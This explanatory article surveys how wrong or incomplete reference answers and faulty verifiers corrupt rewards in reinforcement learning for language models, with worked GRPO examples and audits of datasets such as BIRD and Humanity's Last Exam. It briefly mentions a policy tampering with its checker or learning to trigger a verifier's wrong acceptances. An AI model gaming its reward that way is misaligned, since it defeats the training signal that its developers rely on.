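# Errors and noise in reference answers used as reinforcement learning targets

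## How a reference answer becomes a reward, and how it can be wrong

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model answers the same question several times, a program compares each attempt with a reference answer stored in the training data, and training then makes the matching attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such rewards, traces the term to the training recipe in *Tulu 3* (2024) and credits the method's popularity to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI used such rewards to improve a model's reasoning. Developers began with mathematics and programming and have since moved into science, medicine and open-ended writing, where checking an answer is harder.

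The stored answer is also called the ground truth, gold answer, annotation or label. "Reference answer" is the safest name because it does not presume that the answer is true. Some references are false because a person made a mistake, a program copied the wrong line of a web page, or the facts changed afterwards. Training has no other source for the correct answer, so it rewards the model for matching the false one. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does. Some report that models learn almost as well from badly corrupted references as from clean ones, and others that the corruption cancels most of the benefit of training. Much of this disagreement can be explained by how a reward changes a model.

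### One training step

For each question, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of complete answers, called rollouts. It chooses words with some randomness so that the rollouts differ. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 rollouts per question and used 32 questions in each training step. The final result has to appear in a fixed place, usually a box at the end. A program called the verifier compares the contents of the box with the reference answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the box does not affect this reward. DeepSeek-AI added a second reward for correct formatting.

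An algorithm then has to turn these ones and zeros into a change in the policy. The usual choice, and the one that most of the experiments on wrong references employ, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO ignores the absolute reward and asks how a rollout did against the others in its group. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

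A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The advantage is positive for a rollout that did better than its group's average and negative for one that did worse.

The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, with larger advantages causing larger changes. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the boxed answer. GRPO limits the change in two ways. It gives no credit for further change in a token's probability once the ratio of new to old probability leaves a set range around 1, and it adds a penalty that keeps the policy close to an earlier copy of itself.

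### Eight answers to one question

Suppose the question is how many edges a cube has. The correct answer is 12. Of eight rollouts, five end in 12, two in 10 and one in 7.

With 12 as the reference, five rollouts earn 1 and three earn 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each rollout that ended in 12 has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each of the other three has −0.625 / 0.484 = −1.29. The update pushes the policy towards the reasoning that led to 12 and away from the reasoning in the other three.

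Now suppose whoever wrote the reference miscounted and stored 10. The rollouts are the same, but only two of them now earn a reward. The mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433. The two rollouts that ended in 10 have an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including the five correct ones, have −0.58. The table also shows a third case, where the stored answer is 15 and no rollout matches it.

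| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage, reference 12 | Advantage, reference 10 | Advantage, reference 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0 |

(These figures use the population standard deviation. Software that uses the sample version gives values about 6% smaller.)

Per rollout, the push towards 10 under the wrong reference is more than twice as strong as the push towards 12 under the right one. If a share p of the group earns the reward, each rewarded rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which grows as p shrinks. If the reference had been 7, the single rollout that ended in 7 would have received an advantage of +2.65. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives the most weight to questions that the policy nearly always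 gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This can be useful when the reference is correct, because a rare success on a hard question produces a large update. But a mistaken reference also produces a large update each time the policy matches it, if those matches are rare.

With 15 as the reference, all eight rewards are 0, so every rollout sits exactly at the average. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so all advantages come out as 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens when all eight rollouts are right. A wrong reference can therefore push the policy towards an error or waste a question it might have learned from, depending on whether the policy ever produces that wrong answer.

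### Sound reference, faulty verifier

A correct rollout can also earn 0 when the reference is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give the example of a verifier that rejects 12/36 because the reference is 1/3. The reward depends on both the stored answer and the comparison against it, and either can be wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explicitly separate these two sources of error.

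When a correct rollout is rejected, the reference is at fault if a perfect judge of whether two answers mean the same thing would also reject the rollout after comparing it with the reference. Otherwise, the verifier is at fault. For example, a crude program that rejects "12" because the reference is "12 edges" makes a verifier error. Gupta and Joshi distinguish four sources of error: the reference, the software that extracts and normalizes the answer, the checker or judge, and any access that lets the policy tamper with the checking. Here, the last three all count as the verifier.

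Verifier errors are common enough to confound attempts to measure wrong references. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used mathematics verifiers by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break. Any rejection of a rewrite was therefore a verifier error, and no human had to judge it. The four verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites within their claimed scope. Two settings of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. For one of those settings, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures, which Xin attributes mainly to the trailing full stop and the line break.

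The audit also found a verifier that accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in ten thousand. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the reference was smaller. Xin ran no training, and real rollouts do not contain stray full stops and odd notation in the same proportions as the test, so the percentages measure how fragile these programs are, not the error rate of any particular training run.

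Rule-based verifiers can reject correct answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each problem in a large mathematics dataset four times, then asked two other language models to recheck 226,000 answers that a standard rule-based verifier had rejected. The two models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and found that the models had misjudged one. The verifier most often rejected correct answers because it could not parse ordinary language in the answer or the reference.

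Xu and colleagues then followed GRPO training on 5,000 hard questions, with eight rollouts for each. Early in training, the verifier found no correct rollout for about 50% of the questions, while the language-model judges found none for 35%. The difference consists of groups that received all zeros, as in the last column of the table, only because of notation.

The reward also depends on how the verifier extracts the model's final answer. *Tulu 3* found that looking for the final answer in three ways instead of one could raise a model's reported score on a mathematics benchmark by up to 10 points. That result comes from evaluation, but a training verifier has to find the answer in the same kind of text.

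Zhu and Kang argue that verifier errors are often fixable engineering problems, whereas wrong references persist at scale. This is mostly right, because fixing how a verifier handles full stops corrects that error throughout the dataset, while each wrong reference has to be found and corrected individually. The argument is weaker for prose answers, where the natural fix is to have a language model compare the answers, which shifts the errors toward wrong acceptances. Gupta and Joshi, drawing on Cai and colleagues' measurements on 500 mathematics problems, report 10.4% wrong rejections and no wrong acceptances for a rule-based checker, against 16.2% wrong rejections and 33.6% wrong acceptances for a language model.

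### Four kinds of bad reference

A mistaken reference was wrong from the start, like the answer that a cube has 10 edges. Another example is an annotator's database query that returns the wrong rows for the English question it was meant to answer. Zhu and Kang found errors in more than half of a sample of such question-query pairs. A mistaken reference can cause both kinds of harm at once, because every correct rollout is marked wrong and an incorrect one may be rewarded.

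An outdated reference was correct when it was written but no longer is. For example, NATO had 30 member countries in 2022, but that answer became wrong when Finland joined in April 2023. An outdated reference affects the reward in the same way as a mistaken one. It may be more dangerous, because the policy's pretraining text probably contains the old answer many times, so the policy may already tend to give that answer and the reward can reinforce it.

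An incomplete reference is true but leaves out other right answers. If a problem asks for an integer whose square is 144 and the reference is 12, a rollout that ends in −12 gets no reward. If −12 replaces the two 10s in the group of eight, the advantages are those of the first column: +0.77 for 12 and −1.29 for −12, just as if −12 were an error. If the verifier accepted both, seven rollouts would each get an advantage of +0.38 and the one that ended in 7 would get −2.65. Incompleteness never rewards a wrong answer, but it trains the policy out of correct answers that the annotator did not think of. Zhu and Kang found this problem in answers that earlier researchers had classed as incorrect, some of which were valid solutions missing from the reference.

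An ambiguous reference is one of several defensible answers to the same question. Sometimes the question is underspecified. A request for a company's best customers last year could mean those who spent the most or those who ordered most often, and "last year" could be the calendar year or the financial year. In other cases the question is clear but experts disagree, as two physicians might about which drug to try first for a patient described in three lines. The dataset then contains the view of whichever expert wrote the answer.

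Ambiguity looks like incompleteness but needs a different remedy. An annotator can list every integer whose square is 144, but nobody can list every defensible treatment without first deciding who counts as an expert and how much support a view needs. The term "wrong reference" therefore fits a mistaken, outdated or incomplete answer, while an ambiguous answer leaves open what the correct reward would have been. Gupta and Joshi concede something similar when they define the true reward as the one the designer intends.

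### Rates and patterns of error

A reward's false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that earn it, and its false negative rate is the share of correct answers that do not. When the cube's reference is 10, none of the five correct rollouts earns the reward and two of the three incorrect ones do, so the false negative rate is 100% and the false positive rate is 67%. When the reference is 15, the false negative rate is still 100%, but the false positive rate is 0%. If the two rates add up to more than 100%, incorrect answers earn the reward more often than correct ones. For this reason, some researchers combine the rates into Youden's index, which is one minus their sum and is negative in that case.

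In Xu and colleagues' audit, 38.5% of the answers the verifier rejected were correct. A false negative rate would instead divide these wrongly rejected answers by all correct answers, including the many that the verifier accepted. Cai and colleagues cite the 38.5% as a false negative rate, and Xin repeats the mistake.

The rates also don't show the pattern of the errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random noise from systematic error. With random noise, the reward flips by chance. The probability of a flip may differ between correct and incorrect answers but does not otherwise depend on the question or the content of the rollout. If the reward flips for one of the five rollouts that ended in 12, that rollout gets an advantage of −1 while the other four get +1. The next time the question comes up, the flip may affect a different rollout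 or none. In the long run, these flips don't favor any particular wording or number, and the two rates stay the same throughout training.

A systematic error recurs whenever the question or the answer has a certain property. For example, a verifier might reject every answer that ends in a full stop, or accept any number within one part in ten thousand of the reference. The rate of such errors can change during training, because the policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers a wrong rejection or to produce whatever triggers a wrong acceptance.

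Within a single question, a wrong reference is a systematic error. If the reference is wrongly given as 10, every rollout that ends in 10 is rewarded. How often that happens depends on the length of training. DeepSeek-AI's run passed over its questions about 1.6 times, while Xu and colleagues went through theirs 12 times. Across a whole dataset, the errors may not be systematic. A thousand references from an annotator who always misreads the same rule share a pattern that a policy can pick up, while a thousand unrelated slips do not.

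## What audits have found in web-extracted and expert-written datasets

The harm wrong reference answers can do depends first on how many there are, which can only be found by rechecking the stored answers. Researchers who audited various datasets report errors in 3.4% to 62% of items. For Humanity's Last Exam alone, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, error rates calculated from the published counts range from 15% to 73%. The datasets differ in quality, but the auditors also differed in what they counted as an error, how they settled disputes and which items they checked.

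Wrong labels were a problem before language models. Researchers at MIT rechecked ten widely used test sets and, as VentureBeat reported, found that 3.4% of the labels were wrong on average. They counted just over 2,900 errors in the validation set of ImageNet, a large database of labeled photographs, and more than five million in QuickDraw, a collection of 50 million drawings by players of a Google game. An earlier MIT study concluded that about 20% of ImageNet's photographs contain several objects, so a correct label can leave out other correct answers. Auditors who count only false labels will therefore report a much lower figure than those who also count incomplete ones, and the same holds for reference answers.

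### Exam papers and question banks

Many reference answers come from the answer keys of published exercises. To reuse one, a program has to find the question in a web page or document, separate it from the answer options, and match it to the right entry in the key. That entry is often just the number or letter of an option, so it stays correct only if the program has extracted the options correctly.

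*JFinBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark made from Japanese financial certification exams, lists two mistakes that human reviewers caught in early versions. The extraction program sometimes mistook a list of conditions inside a question for the answer options. It also copied page-turn notices, such as "continued on the next page", into the question text.

One of the benchmark's accounting questions shows the effect the first mistake could have. It lists four statements about company audits (here labelled A to D) and asks which combination is correct. Each of the six numbered options is a pair of statements, and the key is 4, which stands for B and C. A program that mistook the four statements for the options would still store 4, but 4 would now point to D, which is not part of the examiners' answer. The reference would be wrong even though the program copied the examiners' correct key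 exactly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an evaluation of language models on statistics exams, looked for wrong answer keys among 73 multiple-choice questions. The researchers compared the key with the original exam materials only where no more than one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among the 25 questions from a high-school exam called ACTM, and none among the 48 from the other two exams. One wrong key said that a study supported neither type of inference when it supported an inference about the population, and the other gave three sampling methods in the wrong order. This check would have missed any wrong key that several models happened to match, so there may be more than two.

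Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem at a much larger scale in *Aryabhata 2*. They work for PhysicsWallah, an Indian online teaching company, and used its question banks to train a model for India's competitive entrance exams. They removed about 24% of the 1.78 million questions, including ones that relied on a picture, had formulas that would not typeset or lacked information needed to solve them. While inspecting the data, they noticed that some answer keys were incorrect or inconsistent. They then had language models try to reproduce the remaining 1.36 million answers and kept the 1.25 million that the models could match.

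The answer keys for the 8% of questions they dropped are unconfirmed, and some are surely right, since a question may have been too hard for the model that attempted it. A wrong key would also have passed the check if the model made the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. The dropped share was almost the same in physics (8.2%), chemistry (8.0%) and mathematics (8.1%), although the smaller model that Rastogi and colleagues went on to train was much weaker in chemistry. If difficulty were the main cause, chemistry would probably have lost more questions. This is only a hint that other causes contributed, because the model that did the checking was larger and may not have been as weak in chemistry.

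### Right answers missing from the reference

Incomplete references are harder to notice than false ones because the stored answer is true. Zhu and Kang found some in a dataset that other researchers had built to contain only wrong answers. Those researchers ran a small mathematics model on problems from DeepScaleR, a collection used for reinforcement learning, and kept the answers that did not match the reference. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and judged 8 to be right.

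Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. They gave GPT-5 Pro each problem with its reference and asked for every valid answer. A rule-based verifier compared the supposedly wrong answers with this longer list, and GPT-5 looked for matches that the verifier had missed because of notation. Zhu and Kang inspected 100 of the results by hand, rewrote GPT-5's instructions to address the mistakes they saw, and found no mistakes in a fresh 100. In 9.0% of the set, the reference had left out a valid answer. They removed these problems and those where answers had failed only because of notation, 16.4% of the set in total, which left 12,769 problems.

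These percentages do not apply to DeepScaleR as a whole, because the set contained only problems on which the model and the reference disagreed, where incomplete references are concentrated. The 9.0% figure could also be too high. Zhu and Kang wanted to build a dataset with no right answers rather than to estimate these percentages, so needlessly dropping a problem because GPT-5 Pro had listed an invalid answer did them no harm.

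The hand-read sample suggests that the share of right answers is higher than 16.4%. If that were the true share, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time. Either the first sample was unusual or the later check missed some right answers, even though the final inspection was clean. Zhu and Kang call the share "at least 16%", which fits both possibilities.

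### One person's clean-up

One person can check every odd value in a small dataset. Strick van Linschoten (2026) describes doing this before using a dataset for reinforcement learning, in *Is this data actually good, or does it just look good?* The dataset pairs press releases from ISAF, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, with facts extracted from them, such as the province where an incident happened. Afghanistan has 34 provinces, but the province column had 38 different values. In 197 cases it had "paktya" where he expected "paktia".

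A lookup table easily corrected the spelling. Strictly speaking, a misspelling like this causes verifier errors, not reference errors. But a verifier that requires an exact match would reject the usual spelling all 197 times, and correcting the column is simpler than writing a verifier that accepts variants.

Other entries required a decision. Some read "southern Afghanistan" because the press release named no province. He could have entered Kandahar, a southern province, but chose "unknown" because a guess would give the model a certainty that the source does not support. Others named two provinces or contained only question marks.

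In another group of rows, each entry was correct on its own, but some press releases report several incidents and the dataset has a row for each, so the same text appears several times with different answers. A rollout that correctly extracts the Khost incident gets no reward if the current row is about Kandahar. Strick van Linschoten kept these rows but made sure that no press release appeared in both the training and test portions. Most of the faults he had fixed in the training portion also appeared in the test portion. He kept the original column and added two more, one with the cleaned value and one recording what he had done.

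### Database queries in BIRD

The highest error rate in these audits comes from BIRD, the source of the faulty question-query pairs mentioned in the previous section. Developers use it to train and test models that translate English questions into the database language SQL. Zhu and Kang drew 600 pairs at random from the training portion. One author proposed corrections where they seemed necessary and revised them until a second author was satisfied. Another author settled the two cases in which they could not agree. They corrected 372 pairs, or 62%, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way.

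A rate this high is plausible for the task. Zhu and Kang cite earlier studies that found errors in more than half of BIRD, and they attribute these errors to the ambiguity of ordinary language and to the way a query's correctness depends on the data. For instance, a query that counts customers gives the wrong total if some customers appear twice in the table, and the annotator can discover this only by looking at the table.

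The procedure may still have raised the figure somewhat. The second author judged proposed corrections, and accepting a correction is easier than coming up with it independently. Two unresolved conflicts in 600 could mean that the errors were obvious, or that the second author tended to accept the proposals. A second annotator who wrote a query from scratch, without seeing either version, would have helped to show which explanation was right. Some corrected pairs may also have been ambiguous to begin with, in which case the new query is clearer but the old one was not wrong.

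### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a training-data company, created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to test expert knowledge. Its questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees (Phan, Gatti et al., *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question they accepted could become a co-author.

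A question with an exact answer qualified only if all the leading language models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the qualifying questions, but the organizers did not expect them to verify a solution in full if this would take more than five minutes. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, reports that more than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 submissions. Reviewers narrowed the submissions to 6,000 candidates, from which the organizers took the 2,500 public questions and a private set.

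The rule that models must fail a question lets wrong reference answers through. If the contributor's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, and the question qualifies. Suppose that 5% of drafts have a wrong answer and that the models fail 15% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 drafts, nearly all of the 50 faulty ones qualify, along with about 142 of the 950 sound ones. About 26% of the qualifying questions then have a wrong answer, five times the share among the drafts. Both starting percentages are invented, but together they let through 19% of drafts, about the same as the real share of attempts. Later review would also have removed some of the faulty questions.

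FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that FutureHouse ran its agent Crow on all 321 text-only questions in those subjects and consulted independent experts. Peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse's own figure for the contradicted answers was 29%, plus or minus 3.7 points. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

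Some of FutureHouse's examples are clearer errors than others. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, an element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse pointed out that chemists predict it would be a solid, and that published accounts of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The reference answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the relevant US pharmacy standard as allowing an hour only for vials and requiring immediate use of ampules. If they are right, the reference answer is plainly wrong, and a model trained on it would be rewarded for unsafe advice.

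The third example is weaker evidence of an error. The reference answer stated that adult snakeflies, a kind of predatory insect, have been seen feeding on nectar, and the contributor mentioned several papers that recorded it. FutureHouse could not find a good source for the claim, and its researchers had found studies of related insects that suggested otherwise, but a failed search does not prove that no such observation exists.

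Phan and colleagues later published their own figures. Before release, they had audited 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults throughout the dataset, and then audited another 300. This gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%. They calculated that the rate would have been 25% if a single dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question, a rule they describe as close to FutureHouse's approach.

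The two groups chose slightly different questions, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But changing the rule raises the 18% figure to 25%, which accounts for 7 of the 11 points between it and FutureHouse's 29%. The 25% figure is just outside FutureHouse's margin of error. Most of the dispute is therefore about how to treat an answer after one expert objects to it.

Phan and colleagues give three reasons to continue the review after a reviewer objects. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others had missed it. Some questions rest on the contributor's own laboratory work, which reviewers cannot look up. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, so a reviewer who wants an indisputable answer will object to all of them. These are good reasons not to count every objection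 as an error. But the procedure also lets contributors reply, and they know their subject well and have a prize or a publication at stake, so some reviewers may have dropped valid objections. When only the contributor can confirm an answer, outsiders can't tell whether it is correct.

### A full recheck of Humanity's Last Exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, judging the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Outside experts assessed each part, language models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Of the 2,500 items, 668 (27%) passed without changes. Two teams of experts independently proposed corrections for the items that seemed repairable, and the in-house experts chose or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items (46%). The team left the other 689 (28%) as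 uncertain because settling them would have taken outside sources, unusual assumptions or expertise it lacked, or because the experts could not agree.

The error rate for answers is below 73%, because about half of the 1,832 items that did not pass at first had fully valid answers. Some of the 1,143 needed a change only in the worked solution, which does not affect scoring, and an uncertain answer may well be right.

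A better estimate comes from the scores Zhai and colleagues report for text-only questions before and after their revisions. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set and 38.04 points on the items whose question or answer they had changed. If the whole gain came from those items, they make up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives almost exactly the same share for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. So Zhai and colleagues seem to have changed the question or answer in about a quarter of the text-only items. This is close to the 25% that Phan and colleagues got by counting every dissent, although the estimate for Zhai and colleagues covers more subjects and includes repairs to the wording of questions.

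Most of the faulty answers were incorrect, and the rest were incomplete, vague or badly formatted. Incorrect answers made up about 70% of the answer faults in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. The share of uncertain cases varied far more by subject. Among the items that had not passed, 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of those in biology and medicine were wrong, and few were uncertain. In engineering and the humanities, about two thirds to three quarters were uncertain. This is partly because the auditors repaired items only in five fields where they could settle what was correct. In other fields, they left questions as uncertain if the answer depended on convention or judgment.

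One of Zhai and colleagues' corrections shows that an error can be hard to distinguish from a defensible answer. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second "draft" model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. It asked how often the main model would accept the proposals if the same model played both roles. The reference answer was less than 100% of the time, because the two roles use slightly different calculations on the graphics chip and the results can differ by tiny amounts. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is what the formula gives. That is correct for the algorithm, but an engineer who has run the test might still defend the original answer.

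Zhai and colleagues cite the models' higher scores as a sign that the corrections are right. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose question or answer was changed. But language models also helped check the items, and the experts who approved the repairs had the models' answers as part of their evidence. A correction that agreed with the models was more likely to be approved, and the models would then score higher on that item even if the correction was wrong.

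References can also go out of date. Under the HLE guidelines, reviewers were to make sure that legal questions included a date, such as "as of 2024", so that a change in the law would not make the answer wrong. Zhai and colleagues put questions that later theory has overturned in a separate category, but this was not the most common fault in any subject.

### Other expert-written sets

HLE's five-minute rule was unusual. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for mathematics questions that experts wrote for a workshop. Contributors had to write out their solutions, which in several cases exposed a mistake and changed the answer. They also read one another's questions and solutions, which led to further corrections, some major. After the workshop, a language model reviewed every item. Finally, the authors rechecked the questions that no model had solved, which are more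 likely to have wrong reference answers.

Longer review does not remove every fault. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. For the blog post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well each task's tests covered its instructions. Claude flagged 15 tasks, of which the blogger judged two to be false alarms and could not judge another three. Most of the faults lay in the tests, which take the place of a reference answer in programming tasks. In one task, the stored solution itself broke the instructions by accepting internet addresses that it should have rejected.

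### When disagreement is not an error

*HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can choose what a particular character would do in a given situation. In an audit, three experts who had not helped build the benchmark answered 176 of its multiple-choice questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed option on 157 questions, and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert reviewed those 19 and upheld the key every time.

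The fourth expert judged that none of the references was wrong. If a question is flagged whenever at least one expert disagrees with the key, as in the stricter count for HLE, the rate is 10.8%. Of the three experts' 528 answers, 19 differed from the key, so a single expert's answer would have failed to match 3.6% of the time. This last figure may be the most useful for training, because it measures how often a policy that answered like an expert would go unrewarded.

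Experts can disagree without the reference being wrong. An expert may object by mistake and withdraw the objection after seeing the evidence. Two experts may also differ over a close call when a question asks for the best of several options, as these do. The reference is then ambiguous in the sense of the previous section, but the second-best option still gets a reward of 0, the same as an absurd one. Every reference can therefore pass an audit even though training on some of the questions would penalize reasonable answers.

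Audit results can also depend on what the auditors see. The three HEART-Bench experts did not know the key, but the fourth compared the keyed option with the alternatives, and people who know the official answer may be more inclined to accept it. Seeing the proposed corrections in BIRD may likewise make reviewers more inclined to accept them, which would bias the audit toward finding errors.

Auditors may also assume that the original answers are correct. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) presents pairs of cases in which changing one piece of evidence can alter a decision under a fixed rule. Three reviewers examined 400 pairs drawn at random from 6,913 and found that the change had been carried out faithfully in 389 of them (97.25%). The reviewers assumed that the original labels were correct, and the researchers acknowledge that the audit does not establish this. The 97.25% is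 therefore not a measure of the dataset's overall accuracy.

### Training data and test data

Many of the datasets above exist to test models, so a wrong reference in them distorts a score instead of changing the model, as it would in training data. The table shows each dataset's purpose and what the auditors counted.

| Dataset | Purpose | Items checked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR answers marked wrong | Training | About 15,300 | 9.0% had a valid answer missing from the reference | Zhu and Kang |
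| PhysicsWallah question banks | Training | 1.36 million | 8% not confirmed by a model | Rastogi and colleagues |
| BIRD, training portion | Training | 600 | 62% corrected | Zhu and Kang |
| ISAF press releases | Training and testing | Province column | 38 values for 34 provinces | Strick van Linschoten |
| ACTM statistics exam | Testing | 25 | 2 wrong keys | *Beyond Accuracy* |
| HLE, chemistry and biology | Testing | 321 | About 30% contradicted by the literature | Ríos |
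| HLE, all subjects | Testing | 300 | 15.4% expert disagreement | Phan and colleagues |
| HLE, all subjects | Testing | 2,500 | 27% passed unchanged | Zhai and colleagues |
| HEART-Bench | Testing | 176 | No wrong keys, one dissenter on 10.8% | *HEART-Bench* |

Developers could train on the 2,500 HLE questions, which are public. The *Nature* paper separately lists models released after they were published, because the developers of those models had access to the questions. The organizers keep a private set to detect models that have adapted to the public one.

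HLE's error rate is weak evidence about ordinary training data, because reviewers saw only questions that strong models had failed. But developers often apply a milder version of this filter to training data, since a policy learns nothing from questions it always gets right. Rastogi and colleagues sampled four answers to each question, left questions with all four marked correct out of the main training phases, and saved those with none marked correct for the last phase. A question with a wrong reference is likely to be in the last group, because the model's correct answers don't match the reference. Rastogi and colleagues had checked their references beforehand, which should have removed many of these questions. Without such a check, a dataset with few wrong references overall could still have many among its hardest questions, where a single match produces the largest update.

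## The view that reinforcement learning tolerates wrong references

The error rates in the audits would matter less if models learned well from faulty references. Several groups have tested this by deliberately corrupting the rewards and comparing the results with training on clean rewards. The models trained on corrupted rewards often kept most of the improvement that clean rewards produced, and a mathematical analysis of GRPO gives a reason to expect this.

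### Incorrect and random rewards

The best-known experiment is by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on DeepScaleR problems, and changed only the reward rule between runs. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. Training on the true references raised this by 29.1 percentage points, and training with each reward decided by a coin toss still raised it by 21.4 points. Both gains also appear in the paper's February 2026 revision.

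In another run, Shao and colleagues used references chosen to be wrong. They had the untrained model answer each question 64 times, took its most common answer, and kept only the questions where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for giving that wrong answer. The score rose by 24.1 points, according to the first version of the paper (June 2025), more than it rose with coin-toss rewards. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, incorrect and coin-toss rewards each added 10.2 points, against 15.3 for true references.

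Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why a false reference might still teach something. Many false answers lie close to the true one, so the reasoning that leads to them is mostly sound. And a rollout can match any reference only if it finishes with an answer that the verifier can extract, which already takes some competent work. (Some of the supposedly false references were also correct, as Zhu and Kang later found.)

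These results support an argument for tolerance. A coin toss contains no information about correctness, so on this model and test, 21.4 of the 29.1 points did not depend on the references. Faulty references could therefore put only the remaining 7.7 points at risk unless they did more harm than a coin toss, and even the deliberately wrong ones did not.

The argument does not carry over well to other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with incorrect references, but Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse. Both OLMo2 models improved substantially only with true references. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model, but only on two types of task. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of all these models, true references had a clear advantage, and the other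 rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes this difference from the older tests to contamination, meaning that the model had seen those tests before.

Shao and colleagues think that random rewards strengthened behaviors the model already had, and they recommend such rewards as a control for other experiments. Their results are therefore better evidence that gains on Qwen models can be misleading than that wrong references are safe to use.

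### Flipped rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested tolerance more directly by reversing the reward for a share of the questions, so that correct answers earned 0 and incorrect ones earned 1. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm whose limit on each update GRPO adopted. PPO compares a rollout's reward with a predicted reward, not with the rewards of its group as GRPO does.

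Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 75.85% with clean rewards and to 72.02% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions. These flips reduced the 71-point gain by less than four points. With rewards flipped on half of the questions, the model did not learn.

The low starting score makes the result look somewhat better than it is. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same model on the same test before training. Such a large gap between the two starting scores probably comes from the prompt or from how each group extracted the final answer, so some of the 71 points may come from learning the expected answer format. But even measured from 41.6%, the model trained on flipped rewards would have kept about 89% of the gain from clean rewards.

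A flipped question does more damage than a typical wrong reference. In the cube example, a flip would give the five correct rollouts an advantage of −0.77 and all three incorrect ones +1.29. A wrong reference rewards only the rollouts that make the same mistake, and often there are none. But a flip rewards every incorrect answer equally, so it does not teach the policy a particular mistake. The other 60% of questions all reinforced sound reasoning, which may be why their effect outweighed that of the flipped ones.

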